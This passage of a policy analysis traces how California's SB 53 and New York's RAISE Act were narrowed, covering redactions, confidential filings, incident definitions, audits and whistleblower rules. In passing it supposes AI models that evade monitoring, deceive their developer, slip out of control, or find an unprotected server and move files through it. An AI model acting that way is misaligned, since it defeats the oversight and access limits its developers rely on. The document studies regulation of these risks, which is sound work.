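Legislators also moved much of the oversight work away from the attorney general. Under the 2 September version of the bill, the attorney general's office would have received reports about safety incidents. The floor analysis of that version, in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), reported that the state's Department of Justice, which the attorney general runs, expected to need eight staff and about $2 million a year. The final version sent the reports to the Office of Emergency Services instead. The analysis of that version, also titled California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), estimated that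 office's yearly costs at possibly the low millions of dollars, depending on staffing, and the cost of any new enforcement staff at the Department of Justice at no less than the low hundreds of thousands. Neither estimate includes staff specifically to review redactions. The attorney general can sue over an improper redaction, but would now see incident reports only if the Office of Emergency Services passed them on, and so would have fewer chances to notice that a published framework left something out.

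If the attorney general proves that a large developer redacted too much, the developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for publishing a document that does not comply with the law. Staff described the September amendments as cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million, which is true for the worst cases. But for a violation that put nobody in danger, the July version capped the fine at $10,000, or $100,000 if the developer violated the law knowingly. An abusive redaction that endangers nobody therefore carries a higher maximum fine under the final law than it would have in July. The trade groups complained about a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error".

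### Who narrowed the bill, and why

Committee staff wrote that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns" in their analysis for the September hearing, the second Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). They listed 13 changes, including "simplifying disclosure requirements". Staff had called the bill "light-touch" in July and expected it to give "insight and scrutiny" into how developers work, but in September they called it "very light-touch" and said it would give "some insight and scrutiny". They knew the bill well, but they had just seen several of their committee's July amendments undone and may not have been inclined to describe the result kindly.

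If "opposition" means the three trade groups, it cannot explain all 13 changes. One change raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, but the groups had asked for the opposite. In July they objected that the bill ignored dangerous models from small developers, and in September they made the same objection to the higher threshold. Someone else must have wanted that change, or legislators made it for their own reasons.

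The order of events also suggests that letters alone were not enough. On 12 July the coalition asked for less detail, and four days later Wiener agreed to amendments that required more. Private negotiations followed. At the September hearing, Wiener said he had "worked intensively with stakeholders including the administration" before the floor amendments. Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, told the committee that the amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and stakeholders. CalMatters' transcript does not record who asked for which words. A reasonable guess is that the trade groups made much of the case for summaries and general descriptions, and that legislators accepted it when they needed the signature of a governor who had vetoed the previous bill.

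Companies put pressure on Newsom but said little in public. Transformer reported in *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* that companies complained to Wiener about trade secrets and paperwork mostly in his office, not through newspaper articles as in 2024. Meta had set up a political fund for California, and Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman were backing another. When a committee member asked why the large platforms had taken no position on the bill, Wiener said he could not speak for them.

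In a request that became public, Chris Lehane of OpenAI asked Newsom on 11 August to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had already committed to the Code, so under his proposal it could have followed the Code's much weaker duty to publish summaries instead of California's duty to publish a framework. The final law did not include the proposal. It lets the state recognise equivalent federal rules for reporting incidents, but not for publishing frameworks or model reports, and it does not recognise the EU Code as a substitute.

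Billen also said that the amendments brought the bill closer to the Working Group's recommendations, but that is hard to accept for the documents developers must publish. The group had recommended disclosing outside testers' access and any restrictions on them, and legislators removed those items. The group's caution about concrete vulnerabilities could justify publishing less detail on cybersecurity, but not omitting the reasoning behind a release.

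Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the final amendments, so its public support came too late to explain the changes. It said the bill would turn practices it already followed into legal duties for its competitors as well. Anthropic may have taken part in the earlier negotiations, but its published position on how much detail to require was the opposite of the coalition's. In the endorsement, it called for requiring developers to provide "greater detail about the tests, evaluations, and mitigations they undertake", much of which the July text had required. It also said that sharing such information "strengthens rather than weakens our work".

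## SB 53 in 2025: what goes only to the state, and who may speak

SB 53's redaction clause covers only the documents that developers publish. In September 2025 legislators moved one kind of document out of public view and stopped requiring others. They also reduced the number of people the law protects for telling officials about a danger.

### Internal-use assessments

A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, for example to write code or run experiments. A model that can evade monitoring could do damage during that time. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered disclosure about this stage important because "the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment".

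Under the July text, a large developer had to post its internal-use assessments on its website, on a schedule set in its safety framework. It could redact them if it gave reasons. Under the law the Legislature passed, the developer instead sends a summary of each assessment to the Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless it gives the office another reasonable schedule in writing. The public can still read about the developer's approach to these risks in the framework, but cannot read the assessments' findings.

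When Wiener explained the change at the September hearing, he said the companies had not yet released these models, according to CalMatters' transcript. That is a fair reason for some secrecy, because an assessment of an unreleased model could show competitors what the model can do and how close it is to release.

Neither the CalChamber coalition nor Chamber of Progress had specifically asked for this change in the July letters that committee staff reprinted, and the coalition objected to the new arrangement too. According to the September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the coalition called quarterly filing unnecessary and warned that without "ironclad safeguards" criminals or foreign adversaries might get the summaries from the state. In its letter supporting the bill, Anthropic listed the confidential summaries among the bill's provisions.

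The new arrangement also removes the duty to justify omissions. A developer that leaves a finding out of a summary does not have to mark the gap, although it would have to in a published document. The ban on misleading statements still applies, and the attorney general can seek a fine if the developer fails to send a compliant summary. But the law does not specify what a summary must contain.

### What officials may do with the reports

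Several of the law's confidentiality rules were already in the version that Wiener accepted on 16 July. The table compares that version with the enacted law.

| Rule | July text | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Public-records exemption | Incident reports, whistleblower reports and audit summaries | Incident reports, whistleblower reports and internal-use assessments |
| Access by state staff | No special limit | Only staff with a "specific need to know" may see internal-use reports |
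| Sharing with the Legislature, the governor, federal government and state agencies | Attorney general may share incident reports, whistleblower reports and audit summaries | Attorney general or Office of Emergency Services may share incident and whistleblower reports, after strongly considering risks to trade secrets and security |
| Anonymised annual reports from January 2027 | Attorney general reports on incidents, whistleblowers and audits | Office of Emergency Services reports on incidents; attorney general reports on whistleblowers |

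In both versions, officials must leave out of the annual reports anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

The public-records exemption seems to have come from the committee, not from industry. Staff did not mention one in their summary of the bill as it stood on 8 July, but they included it in the amendments of 16 July, which otherwise required more disclosure from developers. The trade groups had not asked for it in their letters. The exemption is easy to justify because a developer must report an incident within 15 days and may not have fixed the weakness by then.

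The exemption has no time limit. The state could refuse to release a report about a flaw that the developer fixed ten years earlier, and SB 53 does not require it to release a redacted version. The exemption doesn't stop developers from publishing their own reports, or members of the public from publicising incidents they have reported to the office.

Internal-use summaries have the fewest readers. The sharing rule does not mention them, and neither annual report has to cover them. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports from developers, but the law does not require it to review internal-use summaries, though it may well do so. The office might also be able to show them to another official with a need to know, but neither the attorney general nor a legislator has an express right to see them.

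The annual reports go to the Legislature and the governor, and committee staff expected them to be public. Anonymity may limit their usefulness. The San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation, counted only five companies the law would cover: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. With so few, a detailed account of an incident could reveal whose model was involved, so officials may have to publish little more than totals.

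### Whether confidential filing tells the state more

Competitors, attackers, journalists and plaintiffs' lawyers can all read a risk assessment that a company posts online, so the company will word it cautiously and redact a good deal. Under the July text, officials had no special right to see the redacted passages, so they would have seen only the public version.

Suppose the developer with the unprotected backup server tests an unreleased model internally, and the model finds the server and moves files through it. No sensible company would publish that while the server was still unprotected, but it could tell an office bound to keep the information secure. If a second company reported similar behaviour, officials could recognise a pattern that neither company could see alone. The EU relies on the same reasoning when it asks developers to send full model reports to the AI Office.

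California gets only part of this benefit, because developers send it summaries of their assessments. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no express power to demand the full assessment, question the developer or order it to fix a problem. The office mainly prepares for and responds to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, and the law does not require it to hire AI specialists. A company that doubts the security of the office's computers also has a reason to keep its summaries short.

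Part of the argument for publication is that it would let outsiders check on the officials. Unless the summaries are public, nobody outside the office can tell whether they arrive on time, whether they are frank, or whether anyone acts on them. Committee staff raised a similar worry in July, that if only the attorney general saw incident reports, other officials who could respond to a risk might overlook it. They proposed the anonymised annual report as a remedy, but legislators did not extend it to internal-use assessments.

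Publication also lets a company's employees check its claims. An engineer who reads on the company website that a model never got around its monitoring may know this is false, but will probably never see a summary that the legal department sends to the state.

Legislators could have required developers both to send the full assessment to the state and to publish a redacted version, much as SB 1047 would have done with frameworks. For internal-use assessments, they required only that developers send the state a confidential summary. The case for telling the state more is therefore a good argument for a stronger law than the one they passed.

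### Incidents that developers no longer have to report

In the July text, any theft of model weights was a critical safety incident, as was any unauthorised access to them or modification of them. The amendments of 5 September added the condition that the event "results in death or bodily injury". Three other categories shrank or disappeared:

- Loss of control over a model no longer counts if it damages only property.
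- A model's deception of its developer counts only if it demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.
- Developers no longer have to report the first time a model reaches one of their own danger thresholds, a duty that the committee had added in July.

If an intruder copied the imaginary developer's weights through the backup server, the July text would have required the company to tell the attorney general within 15 days. The enacted law requires the company to tell the state only if someone is hurt, which might happen months later, and somebody would still have to connect the injury to the stolen model.

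Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told the San Francisco Public Press that theft matters even before it causes injury, because a thief with full control of a model's weights can train away its safeguards against dangerous requests. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute called theft "a huge, huge red flag" because it could lead to the injuries that must now occur before California requires a report. An earlier report would let officials warn other developers or look for the thief.

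Legislators could have excluded trivial access from the July wording and still required companies to report stolen weights. The wording was open to reasonable objections, since "unauthorized access" could include an employee opening the wrong folder, and many trivial reports might hide the serious ones. The coalition also complained in July that the incident rules had "vague triggers" and would make developers report events in products that other companies had built on their models. That complaint hardly applies to theft from a developer's own servers, which the developer is best placed to discover.

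The public could easily have missed the change. In a press release on the California Senate website, Wiener's office gave "loss of model control" as an example of an incident companies must report, but did not mention that the requirement applies only if someone dies or is injured.

### The audits planned for 2030

The July text required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030 to check whether they had substantially followed their safety frameworks. The auditor would have had access to any material reasonably necessary. The audit team needed expertise in both corporate compliance and the technical safety of models.

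The state would have received only a "high-level summary" of the audit, within 30 days of the audit's end, while the developer kept the full report for five years. The summary would have had to present the outcome fairly, and an auditor who broke the rules would have faced a fine of up to $10,000. Because the public-records exemption covered the summaries, the public would have learned about them only through the attorney general's anonymised annual report. SB 1047 would have required developers to publish the audit reports, with redactions.

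Even so, the audits would have given officials an outsider's view of whether a company kept its promises. Committee staff compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. Without audits, the state depends on developers' reports, employees' disclosures and its own investigations.

Legislators probably removed the audit rules from the bill at the end of August. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations, which reviews what bills would cost the state, still described the audits in its analysis for 20 August. It released an amended bill on 29 August, and the floor analysis of the 2 September text no longer mentions them. Saving the state money may not have been the reason, because developers would have hired the auditors and the committee's analysis gives no separate estimate of what the audit rules would cost the state. The timing might still suggest that motive, since the committee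 decides in private which costly bills may proceed.

A shortage of qualified auditors is a more likely reason. Commenters on the Working Group's draft had described the field as immature, with few evaluators and no settled standards. Staff had chosen 2030 to give the field time to grow, and hoped a legal requirement would create demand. The coalition could not have objected to the audits in its letter of 12 July, because the committee proposed them four days later. Andreessen Horowitz had publicly raised confidentiality about SB 1047's audits, and companies may have done so privately about SB 53's, but no published request shows that they did.

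The idea came back in another form in 2026, in a bill that would have a state agency designate expert AI auditors as "independent verification organizations" (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813*).

### Who may tell the state

The July text protected employees from retaliation and defined them broadly as anyone who performed services for the developer, including company officers. The definition also covered contractors, freelancers, unpaid advisers and board members involved in assessing or managing catastrophic risk. The enacted law protects only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

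In its July letter, the coalition argued that abuse of the whistleblower rules could harm a developer's "trade secrets, intellectual property, and reputation". It also argued that even a rule limited to people who worked on severe risks would cover too many people, because it could include anyone who tested models or worked on trust and safety.

The groups' second argument was about employment law. They objected to calling contractors "employees" in the bill because this could create "risks of misclassification", meaning disputes over whether a contractor was legally an employee. They suggested the term "covered person" instead and wrote that it could include both employees and contractors, so their published proposal would have kept contractors protected.

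Legislators went further and removed contractors entirely. Anthropic had asked in 2024 for SB 1047 to drop its whistleblower duties towards contractors, but no published letter from 2025 makes the same request about SB 53. Someone may have asked privately, or the drafters may have found it simpler to remove contractors than to write a new definition.

Legislators also deleted a provision in the July text that barred developers from using a contract to stop an outside safety firm from telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law. The same amendments removed the duty to disclose in the model report whether a developer had restricted its outside testers. SB 53 therefore neither prohibits clauses that stop testers from talking to officials nor requires developers to disclose them. Other laws might make such a clause unenforceable in some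 cases, but a small testing firm that depends on the developer for work may not want to risk breaking it.

The law also sets a higher bar for the danger. The July version required an employee to have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities "pose a catastrophic risk". The enacted version requires a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that stems from a catastrophic risk. Such a risk must threaten more than 50 people with death or serious injury, or property with more than $1 billion in damage. A security engineer who knew about the backup server would need good reason to think the gap could lead to harm on that scale.

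The law also protects covered employees who report a violation of its disclosure rules. If the company had published a false statement about how it protects its weights, the engineer could report that without estimating how many people might die. Employees outside the safety teams can report such violations too, because California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees who report violations of law, and SB 53 expressly preserves that right for them.

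Most employees therefore kept the right to report wrongdoing but lost SB 53's special protection for reporting a serious danger that breaks no law. The Working Group had wanted legislators to consider closing this gap in protection. The looser wording for safety frameworks widens the gap, because employees of a company that makes only vague promises have fewer violations to report.

The law strongly protects employees who do qualify. Once an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Courts can award attorney's fees, and Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that employees can sue for an injunction. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send whistleblowers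 monthly updates and inform their directors every quarter.

The coalition still opposed the whistleblower chapter in September. It argued that existing law was enough and clearly limited to illegal conduct, and that researchers often disagree about what is risky. At the hearing, committee chair Rebecca Bauer-Kahan answered a colleague's doubts by saying the protections would let "good actors" inside the companies come forward.

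### The Public Press investigation

In December 2025 the San Francisco Public Press published an investigation into how the whistleblower rules had changed. Its best evidence came from Sunny Gandhi of Encode, a sponsor of the bill, who said AI companies had pressed Wiener's team to consider the harm insiders could do by revealing proprietary information. Gandhi thought the concern was partly justified, because broad protection might encourage people to misuse it. "We also take seriously the concerns of a lot of the frontier labs", he said, including their wish to protect trade secrets and avoid being "dragged in public".

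Gandhi had supported the bill and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the companies' influence. His account links the narrower protection to secrecy more directly than anything in the legislative documents. But he did not name the companies or attribute particular words to them.

Wiener's office was less forthcoming. Soon after the bill passed, the senator said he could not recall many details of the late amendments. When the news organisation asked who had taken part and why the text had changed, a spokesperson replied, "Unfortunately we are unable to answer these questions." Erik Mebust, Wiener's communications director, said in general terms that the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. He added that Anthropic had provided "technical assistance" and that Wiener had talked with TechNet.

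The reporter requested legislative records that might have provided the details. The Senate Rules Committee released letters that organisations had sent to other committees, but no direct communications with Wiener or his staff. It cited an exemption that allowed, but did not require, it to withhold them.

Some early supporters of the bill were disappointed. Margaux Ewen of the Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, said the narrower definition threatened transparency and accountability. The investigation also compared SB 53 with federal whistleblower laws for aviation, cars and railways, and found that those laws cover contractors and a wider range of safety hazards. This undercuts Wiener's suggestion that protecting reports about lawful but unsafe practices was a "very bold new step".

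SB 53 lets covered employees report a danger before anyone is hurt, because the test is whether the company's activities "pose" a danger. The investigation incorrectly reports that employees are mostly protected only after somebody has been injured or killed. Those conditions come from the definition of a critical safety incident, which determines which employees the whistleblower rules cover. When the reporter asked Wiener about this, he said, "I think it would be before or after", which fits the statute.

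Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, said that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to show that a safety problem would cause so much damage. The law requires reasonable cause, not proof, but an employee whose career is at stake could find that distinction hard to rely on.

### Secrecy, cost and liability

The published letters and explanations support different reasons for different changes.

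| Change in the final law | Reasons on record |
|---|---|
| Internal-use assessments go to the state, not the public | Secrecy: Wiener noted that companies had not released the models |
| Officials must consider trade secrets before sharing reports | Secrecy, judging by the wording; no published request |
| Stolen weights are reportable only after death or injury | The coalition called the incident rules vague and unworkable, but did not ask for this condition |
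| No audits | Concerns about a shortage of auditors and standards |
| Contractors lose protection | Employment-law risk, according to the coalition |
| Only safety staff have special protection | Trade secrets and reputation, according to the coalition and Gandhi |
| A danger must be "specific and substantial" | The coalition wanted a clear legal line, but still found this phrase subjective |

Secrecy is the best-documented reason for limiting who may speak, and a plausible reason for the confidential filings. It would have been a poor reason to drop the audits or the duty to report stolen weights, because the July text already exempted audit summaries and incident reports from public-records requests. The state could have received both without making them public.

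## The RAISE Act, 2025 to 2026: New York adopts California's wording

When Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced New York's RAISE Act in March 2025, its disclosure rules closely followed those of California's vetoed SB 1047. In December, after California's SB 53 had become law, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the whole bill with SB 53's wording. The sponsors negotiated some changes to her version, but most of the law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 matches SB 53.

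### From the March draft to the June bill

The March version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), required a developer to publish its safety framework before deploying a model. The developer could redact whatever was "reasonably necessary" to protect public safety, national security, trade secrets or legally confidential information. Apart from national security, SB 1047 listed the same grounds in the same order. The developer had to give the attorney general access to the full framework on request and keep a copy until five years after the model's deployment ended. SB 1047 gained its five-year rule after Anthropic suggested one in a July 2024 letter, so New York's rule probably came from that letter too.

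The sponsors did not copy SB 1047's public-records exemption. If the attorney general had obtained a full framework, a journalist could have requested it under New York's freedom-of-information law, and the developer would have had to rely on that law's general exceptions to keep it confidential. The bill also did not require developers to explain their redactions.

The March text also required yearly third-party audits. The developer would publish the audit report with redactions and show the attorney general the full report on request. Fines would be a percentage of what the developer had spent on computing power to train its models, so developers would have to report that amount, which competitors would like to know, to the attorney general.

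By early June the legislature had revised the bill. The New York State Senate's amended text set fines at up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and dropped the duty to report computing costs. It let a second body, the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services, ask for the full framework and audit report. Developers could redact the officials' copies only where federal law required it.

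Legislators made deeper cuts before passing the bill later that month. The version they passed, also titled *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), did not require audits or protect whistleblowers. It also dropped the earlier drafts' requirement that a developer's framework be precise enough for an outsider to "readily ascertain" whether the developer was following it. Officials kept their access to the full framework. Developers also had to keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, but the bill gave neither the public nor officials an express right to see those records.

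### What the opponents objected to

In four letters and memos sent in May and June 2025, opponents did not mention trade secrets or ask for any protection of confidential information.

The earliest is the R Street Institute's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025), a joint letter dated 12 May. Its nine signatories included CCIA, NetChoice and Chamber of Progress. They objected to the cost and delay of audits, to liability for other people's misuse of a model, and to New York becoming a "de facto national regulator". They also warned that developers might need approval before releasing a model, although the March text contained no such requirement.

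The Consumer Technology Association's *Memorandum in Opposition* (2025), dated 9 June, criticized vague definitions and the burden on open-source models, and argued that there were not yet enough qualified auditors. A day later the AI Alliance (2025), writing for open-source developers, made similar points about liability. It also objected to the work required by the safety framework, calling it "busy work" that would distract developers from managing risks.

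The letter that dealt most directly with disclosure came from NetChoice, a trade association for online businesses. In *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*, its policy director, Hedger (2025), asked Hochul on 17 June to reject the bill because of conflicting state laws, liability and vague standards. He also argued that making developers describe how they reduce the risk of critical harm would compel speech and so raise First Amendment concerns. A redaction clause would not resolve that objection, because developers would still have to write the document.

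Some of these complaints match later changes. The May letter criticised fines tied to computing costs, and the next version of the bill dropped them. As a result, developers also no longer had to report a commercially sensitive figure, though the letter had not asked for this. Two of the four documents criticised the audits, which legislators removed before the final vote. The Consumer Technology Association's memo came so late that the drafters may already have decided.

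The opponents may not have mentioned trade secrets because the bill had always let developers redact them. Companies could also have raised the subject privately. Bores told Transformer, in *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, that he had given the leading AI companies a draft around October 2024 and another that December. He said some responded with "very substantive engagement", while venture capital groups in California declined to propose edits and later spent money against the bill. He did not say what changes the companies had requested.

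The best-documented spending is by the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and investors including Andreessen Horowitz. In a memo quoted in Route Fifty's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025), the network said that the RAISE Act and other bills went "far beyond targeted oversight" and threatened New York's position as a centre of innovation. State disclosure records examined by Transformer show that it had contracts worth more than $250,000 with lobbying firms. One contract covered online petitions and "hyperlocal activation services". The network also spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. This spending does not show what changes the network wanted to any clause.

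### The governor's rewrite

A New York governor can ask for changes to a bill that the legislature has passed. If the sponsors agree, the governor signs the original bill and the legislature passes a chapter amendment afterwards. If they refuse, they risk a veto. Hochul sent her changes on 9 December, almost six months after the vote and ten weeks after Newsom signed SB 53.

Two people who had read Gov. Kathy Hochul's proposal said she had crossed out the entire bill and inserted SB 53 nearly word for word, according to Issie Lapowsky's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* and David Dayen, executive editor of *The American Prospect*, reported the same. All three reports relied on unnamed sources, possibly some of the same people, but the negotiated law fits their account.

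The proposal would have removed the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, given developers 15 days instead of 72 hours to report most incidents, and capped fines at $1 million. If it followed SB 53 as closely as the sources said, it would also have added California's duty to justify redactions and ended officials' right to read the full framework. Press coverage focused on the ban, the deadlines and the fines, and mentioned neither of these other changes.

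There is good evidence that industry wanted New York to follow California. Axios reported that AI companies and startups had been suggesting that the RAISE Act mirror SB 53 more closely. Dayen reported that Tech:NYC, which represents the city's technology companies, had recently said it wanted the same. But Lapowsky's sources said that Tech:NYC had preferred some of the RAISE Act's own language during negotiations, and that the governor's rewrite went further than the group had asked. Both accounts could be true, since Tech:NYC may have wanted the bill moved closer to SB 53 without wanting all of it replaced.

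The bill's sponsors and opponents also competed for Governor Hochul's goodwill. Tech:NYC and Ron Conway, an investor who opposed the bill, had held fundraisers for her, as had Bores, whose event raised $250,000. In the week of the rewrite, Leading the Future, a political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, began advertising against Bores's campaign for Congress. One of Lapowsky's sources had a "gut reaction" that the ads had scared Hochul. Her spokesperson said that donations had no effect on government decisions.

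Hochul may also have been responding to federal plans. President Trump had announced that week that he would sign an order to establish a single national rulebook for AI, and some people were proposing SB 53 as its basis. Hochul wanted New York's approach to be "a model for the nation", according to her spokesperson, and might reasonably have thought that two large states with the same rules would be harder to override than two with different ones. She did not publicly explain why she chose California's text, so how much each reason mattered is guesswork. None of the reports suggests that she chose it for its redaction clause.

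### What legislators won back

The sponsors had ten days to negotiate. Hochul first treated her proposal as a best offer, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), but she accepted several changes before signing the June bill on 19 December.

One provision restored the 72-hour deadline for incident reports. The clock starts when a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. Another provision required developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each risk, which SB 53 does not require. The sponsors also won a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers in New York, and a maximum fine of $3 million for repeated violations.

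The shorter deadline matters less than it seems, because legislators did not get their original definition of an incident back. Under the June bill, a theft of model weights counted as an incident if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The New York State Senate's chapter amendment, S 8828, uses California's definition, so a developer need not report stolen weights unless someone is hurt. As in California, a developer may still have to report that a model deceived it, even if no harm has occurred.

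The new office is a more substantial gain. Large developers must pay its running costs in proportionate shares, so it depends less on the state budget than the office SB 1047 proposed for California would have. It receives incident reports and quarterly summaries of internal-use assessments. Developers need the office's agreement to send the summaries less often, whereas in California they only have to propose a reasonable schedule in writing. Developers must also tell the office who owns them, and those that are privately held must include anyone with a stake of 5 percent or more.

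Gounardes told City & State that New York had passed "the strongest law in the country". It is stricter than SB 53 on deadlines and detail, but S 8828 contains no whistleblower protections. California's law still has some, even after cuts to its whistleblower chapter.

The legislature introduced the chapter amendment on 6 January 2026 and finished passing it on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The June bill was due to take effect 90 days after she signed it, or around 19 March. On paper, New York officials therefore seem to have had the right to read developers' full frameworks for about a week, though everyone involved knew that the replacement was coming.

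### The two redaction clauses

The June bill and the final law each let a developer redact only what is "necessary" for a listed purpose. The purposes differ, and only the final law requires an explanation.

| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Law as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer may redact | "a safety and security protocol" | Anything it publishes "to comply with this section" |
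| Trade secrets | "protect trade secrets" | "such frontier developer's trade secrets" |
| Safety and security | "protect public safety to the extent the developer can reasonably predict such risks" | "such frontier developer's cybersecurity, public safety, or the national security of the United States" |
| Privacy | "protect employee or customer privacy" | No separate ground |
| Other laws | "prevent the release of confidential information as required by state or federal law", or of information such law "otherwise" controls | "to comply with any federal or state law" |
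| Explanation | Not required | The developer "shall describe the character and justification of such redaction" |

The final law's grounds for redaction are not clearly broader than the June bill's. It adds cybersecurity, but a developer could already have cited public safety to hide a weakness that might let someone steal a dangerous model. The new ground mainly helps developers redact network details whose exposure would put only the company at risk. Developers lost the general privacy ground, and they may now have trouble redacting someone else's trade secret, such as an outside tester's method, because the clause protects only their own. The June bill defined a trade secret in nearly the same words as federal law, but the final law leaves the term undefined, so a court would have to find a definition elsewhere.

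The main improvement is the duty to justify redactions. As in SB 53, a developer may say less if the explanation would reveal what the redaction protects. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, says that developers must explain redactions "where possible". The statute is slightly stricter. It allows a thin explanation only because of the concerns that justify the redaction, so inconvenience or embarrassment is not a valid excuse.

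The duty may also have more effect in New York than in California, where a developer can avoid it by keeping its framework general. New York requires a detailed framework, so the imaginary developer should mention its cap on outgoing network traffic, black out the figures that would help a thief and say why. The requirement for detail applies only to the framework. For model reports, New York copied California in requiring summaries.

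### Whether confidentiality grew

The table compares the four main texts. The entries for the governor's draft are based on the assumption that it matched SB 53 on these points, because the people who read it said the two matched almost everywhere.

| Provision | March 2025 | June 2025 | Governor's draft, December 2025 | Final law, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for redaction | Public safety, national security, trade secrets, legally confidential information | Public safety, trade secrets, privacy, legally protected information | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Same as the governor's draft |
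| Duty to justify redactions | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Officials' access to the full framework | Attorney general, on request | Attorney general and homeland security division, on request, subject to federal law | No express right | No express right |
| Public-records exemption | None | None | Incident reports and internal-use assessments | Incident reports and internal-use assessments, including copies sent to other agencies |
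| Test results | Developer keeps full records; auditor's report is public, with redactions | Developer keeps full records | Public summaries | Public summaries |

The final law is better for ordinary readers than the June bill in two ways. They will learn why a developer has redacted something, and they will get a model report, which the June bill did not require, summarizing the risk assessments and their results. However, the June bill required developers to publish the framework before deploying a model, and IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* notes that the final law drops that timing. The model report must still appear by the day of release.

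Under the June bill, a newspaper could have requested an incident report, and officials would have had to find a reason in the general law to refuse. The final law exempts incident reports from such requests indefinitely. From 2028, the new office must instead produce a yearly report of anonymised, aggregated incident information that leaves out trade secrets and security details.

The exemption appears to contain a drafting mistake. It covers internal-use assessments "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one", but developers send summaries of those assessments to the state under section 1422. Someone seeking the summaries might argue that the exemption does not cover these documents. The argument would probably fail, because the law elsewhere says that developers submit the summaries confidentially, and the assessments themselves follow from the framework that section 1421 requires.

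Officials lost the most from the changes to the June bill. That bill would have let the attorney general's office ask to see redacted passages. The final law requires developers to keep the redacted material for five years but gives nobody an express right to read it. The June bill would also have let the attorney general seek a court order against any violation of the disclosure rules, which could have included an improper redaction. The final law's enforcement section mentions only fines, though it leaves existing legal remedies in place.

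The final law requires developers to justify their redactions, but this duty is weaker because the law no longer gives officials access to the redacted text. Suppose a developer writes that it has withheld the results of a break-in test "to protect cybersecurity". Under the June version, an official could have checked whether the passage described an open gap or an embarrassing failure repaired long ago. Under the final law, the official has the developer's explanation and must find another legal route to the passage itself. More people now learn why text was withheld, but they have to take the developer's word for it.

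The June bill did not require developers to send officials any assessment of models they used only inside the company. The final law requires summaries of these assessments and lets the office share them with other parts of government, including the attorney general. California's sharing rule does not cover such summaries. California also requires officials to weigh trade secrets before sharing a report, while New York lets its officials decide whether to do so.

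Confidentiality grew for the full framework and reports of actual incidents, the documents that matter most in checking a developer's claims. It shrank for model reports and internal-use assessments, but only summaries of these are disclosed. The new office could gain access to more, because the law allows it to consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks. If it obtained unredacted copies, they might be open to public-records requests, because New York's exemption does not mention frameworks. SB 1047's drafters had solved this problem in 2024.

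### How one state's compromise became another's first draft

No one asked in any published letter from New York for stolen model weights to be reportable only after someone is injured, or for officials to lose access to the full framework. New York adopted both provisions with the rest of California's text. California had added the injury condition to SB 53 only in the bill's last amendments, and New York's governor included it in an opening offer three months later.

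A governor's staff has clear reasons to copy a law like SB 53. Another state's lawyers have already worked through the wording, companies have begun preparing to comply, and another governor has already signed it. But the copied text includes the first state's concessions without the arguments behind them. A legislator in Albany who wanted to know why the theft of model weights counted only if it caused an injury would have found no reason in the bill. Not all of the confidentiality provisions New York copied came from industry. The exemption for incident reports seems to have started with committee staff in California.

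Adopting California's wording also shifted the burden of persuasion to the bill's sponsors. In June, anyone who wanted to weaken the 72-hour deadline had to persuade a legislature that had just passed it, but by December the sponsors had to bargain to get it back. They spent part of their ten days recovering provisions from their own bill, which newspapers reported as gains because they went beyond SB 53. One of Lapowsky's sources said that a law that "was always meant to be a floor" had suddenly become the ceiling. Bores disagreed after the signing, telling City & State that New York had proved SB 53 was "merely a first step". The final law does go further than SB 53 in places, but in others it stops short of the bill he had passed in June.

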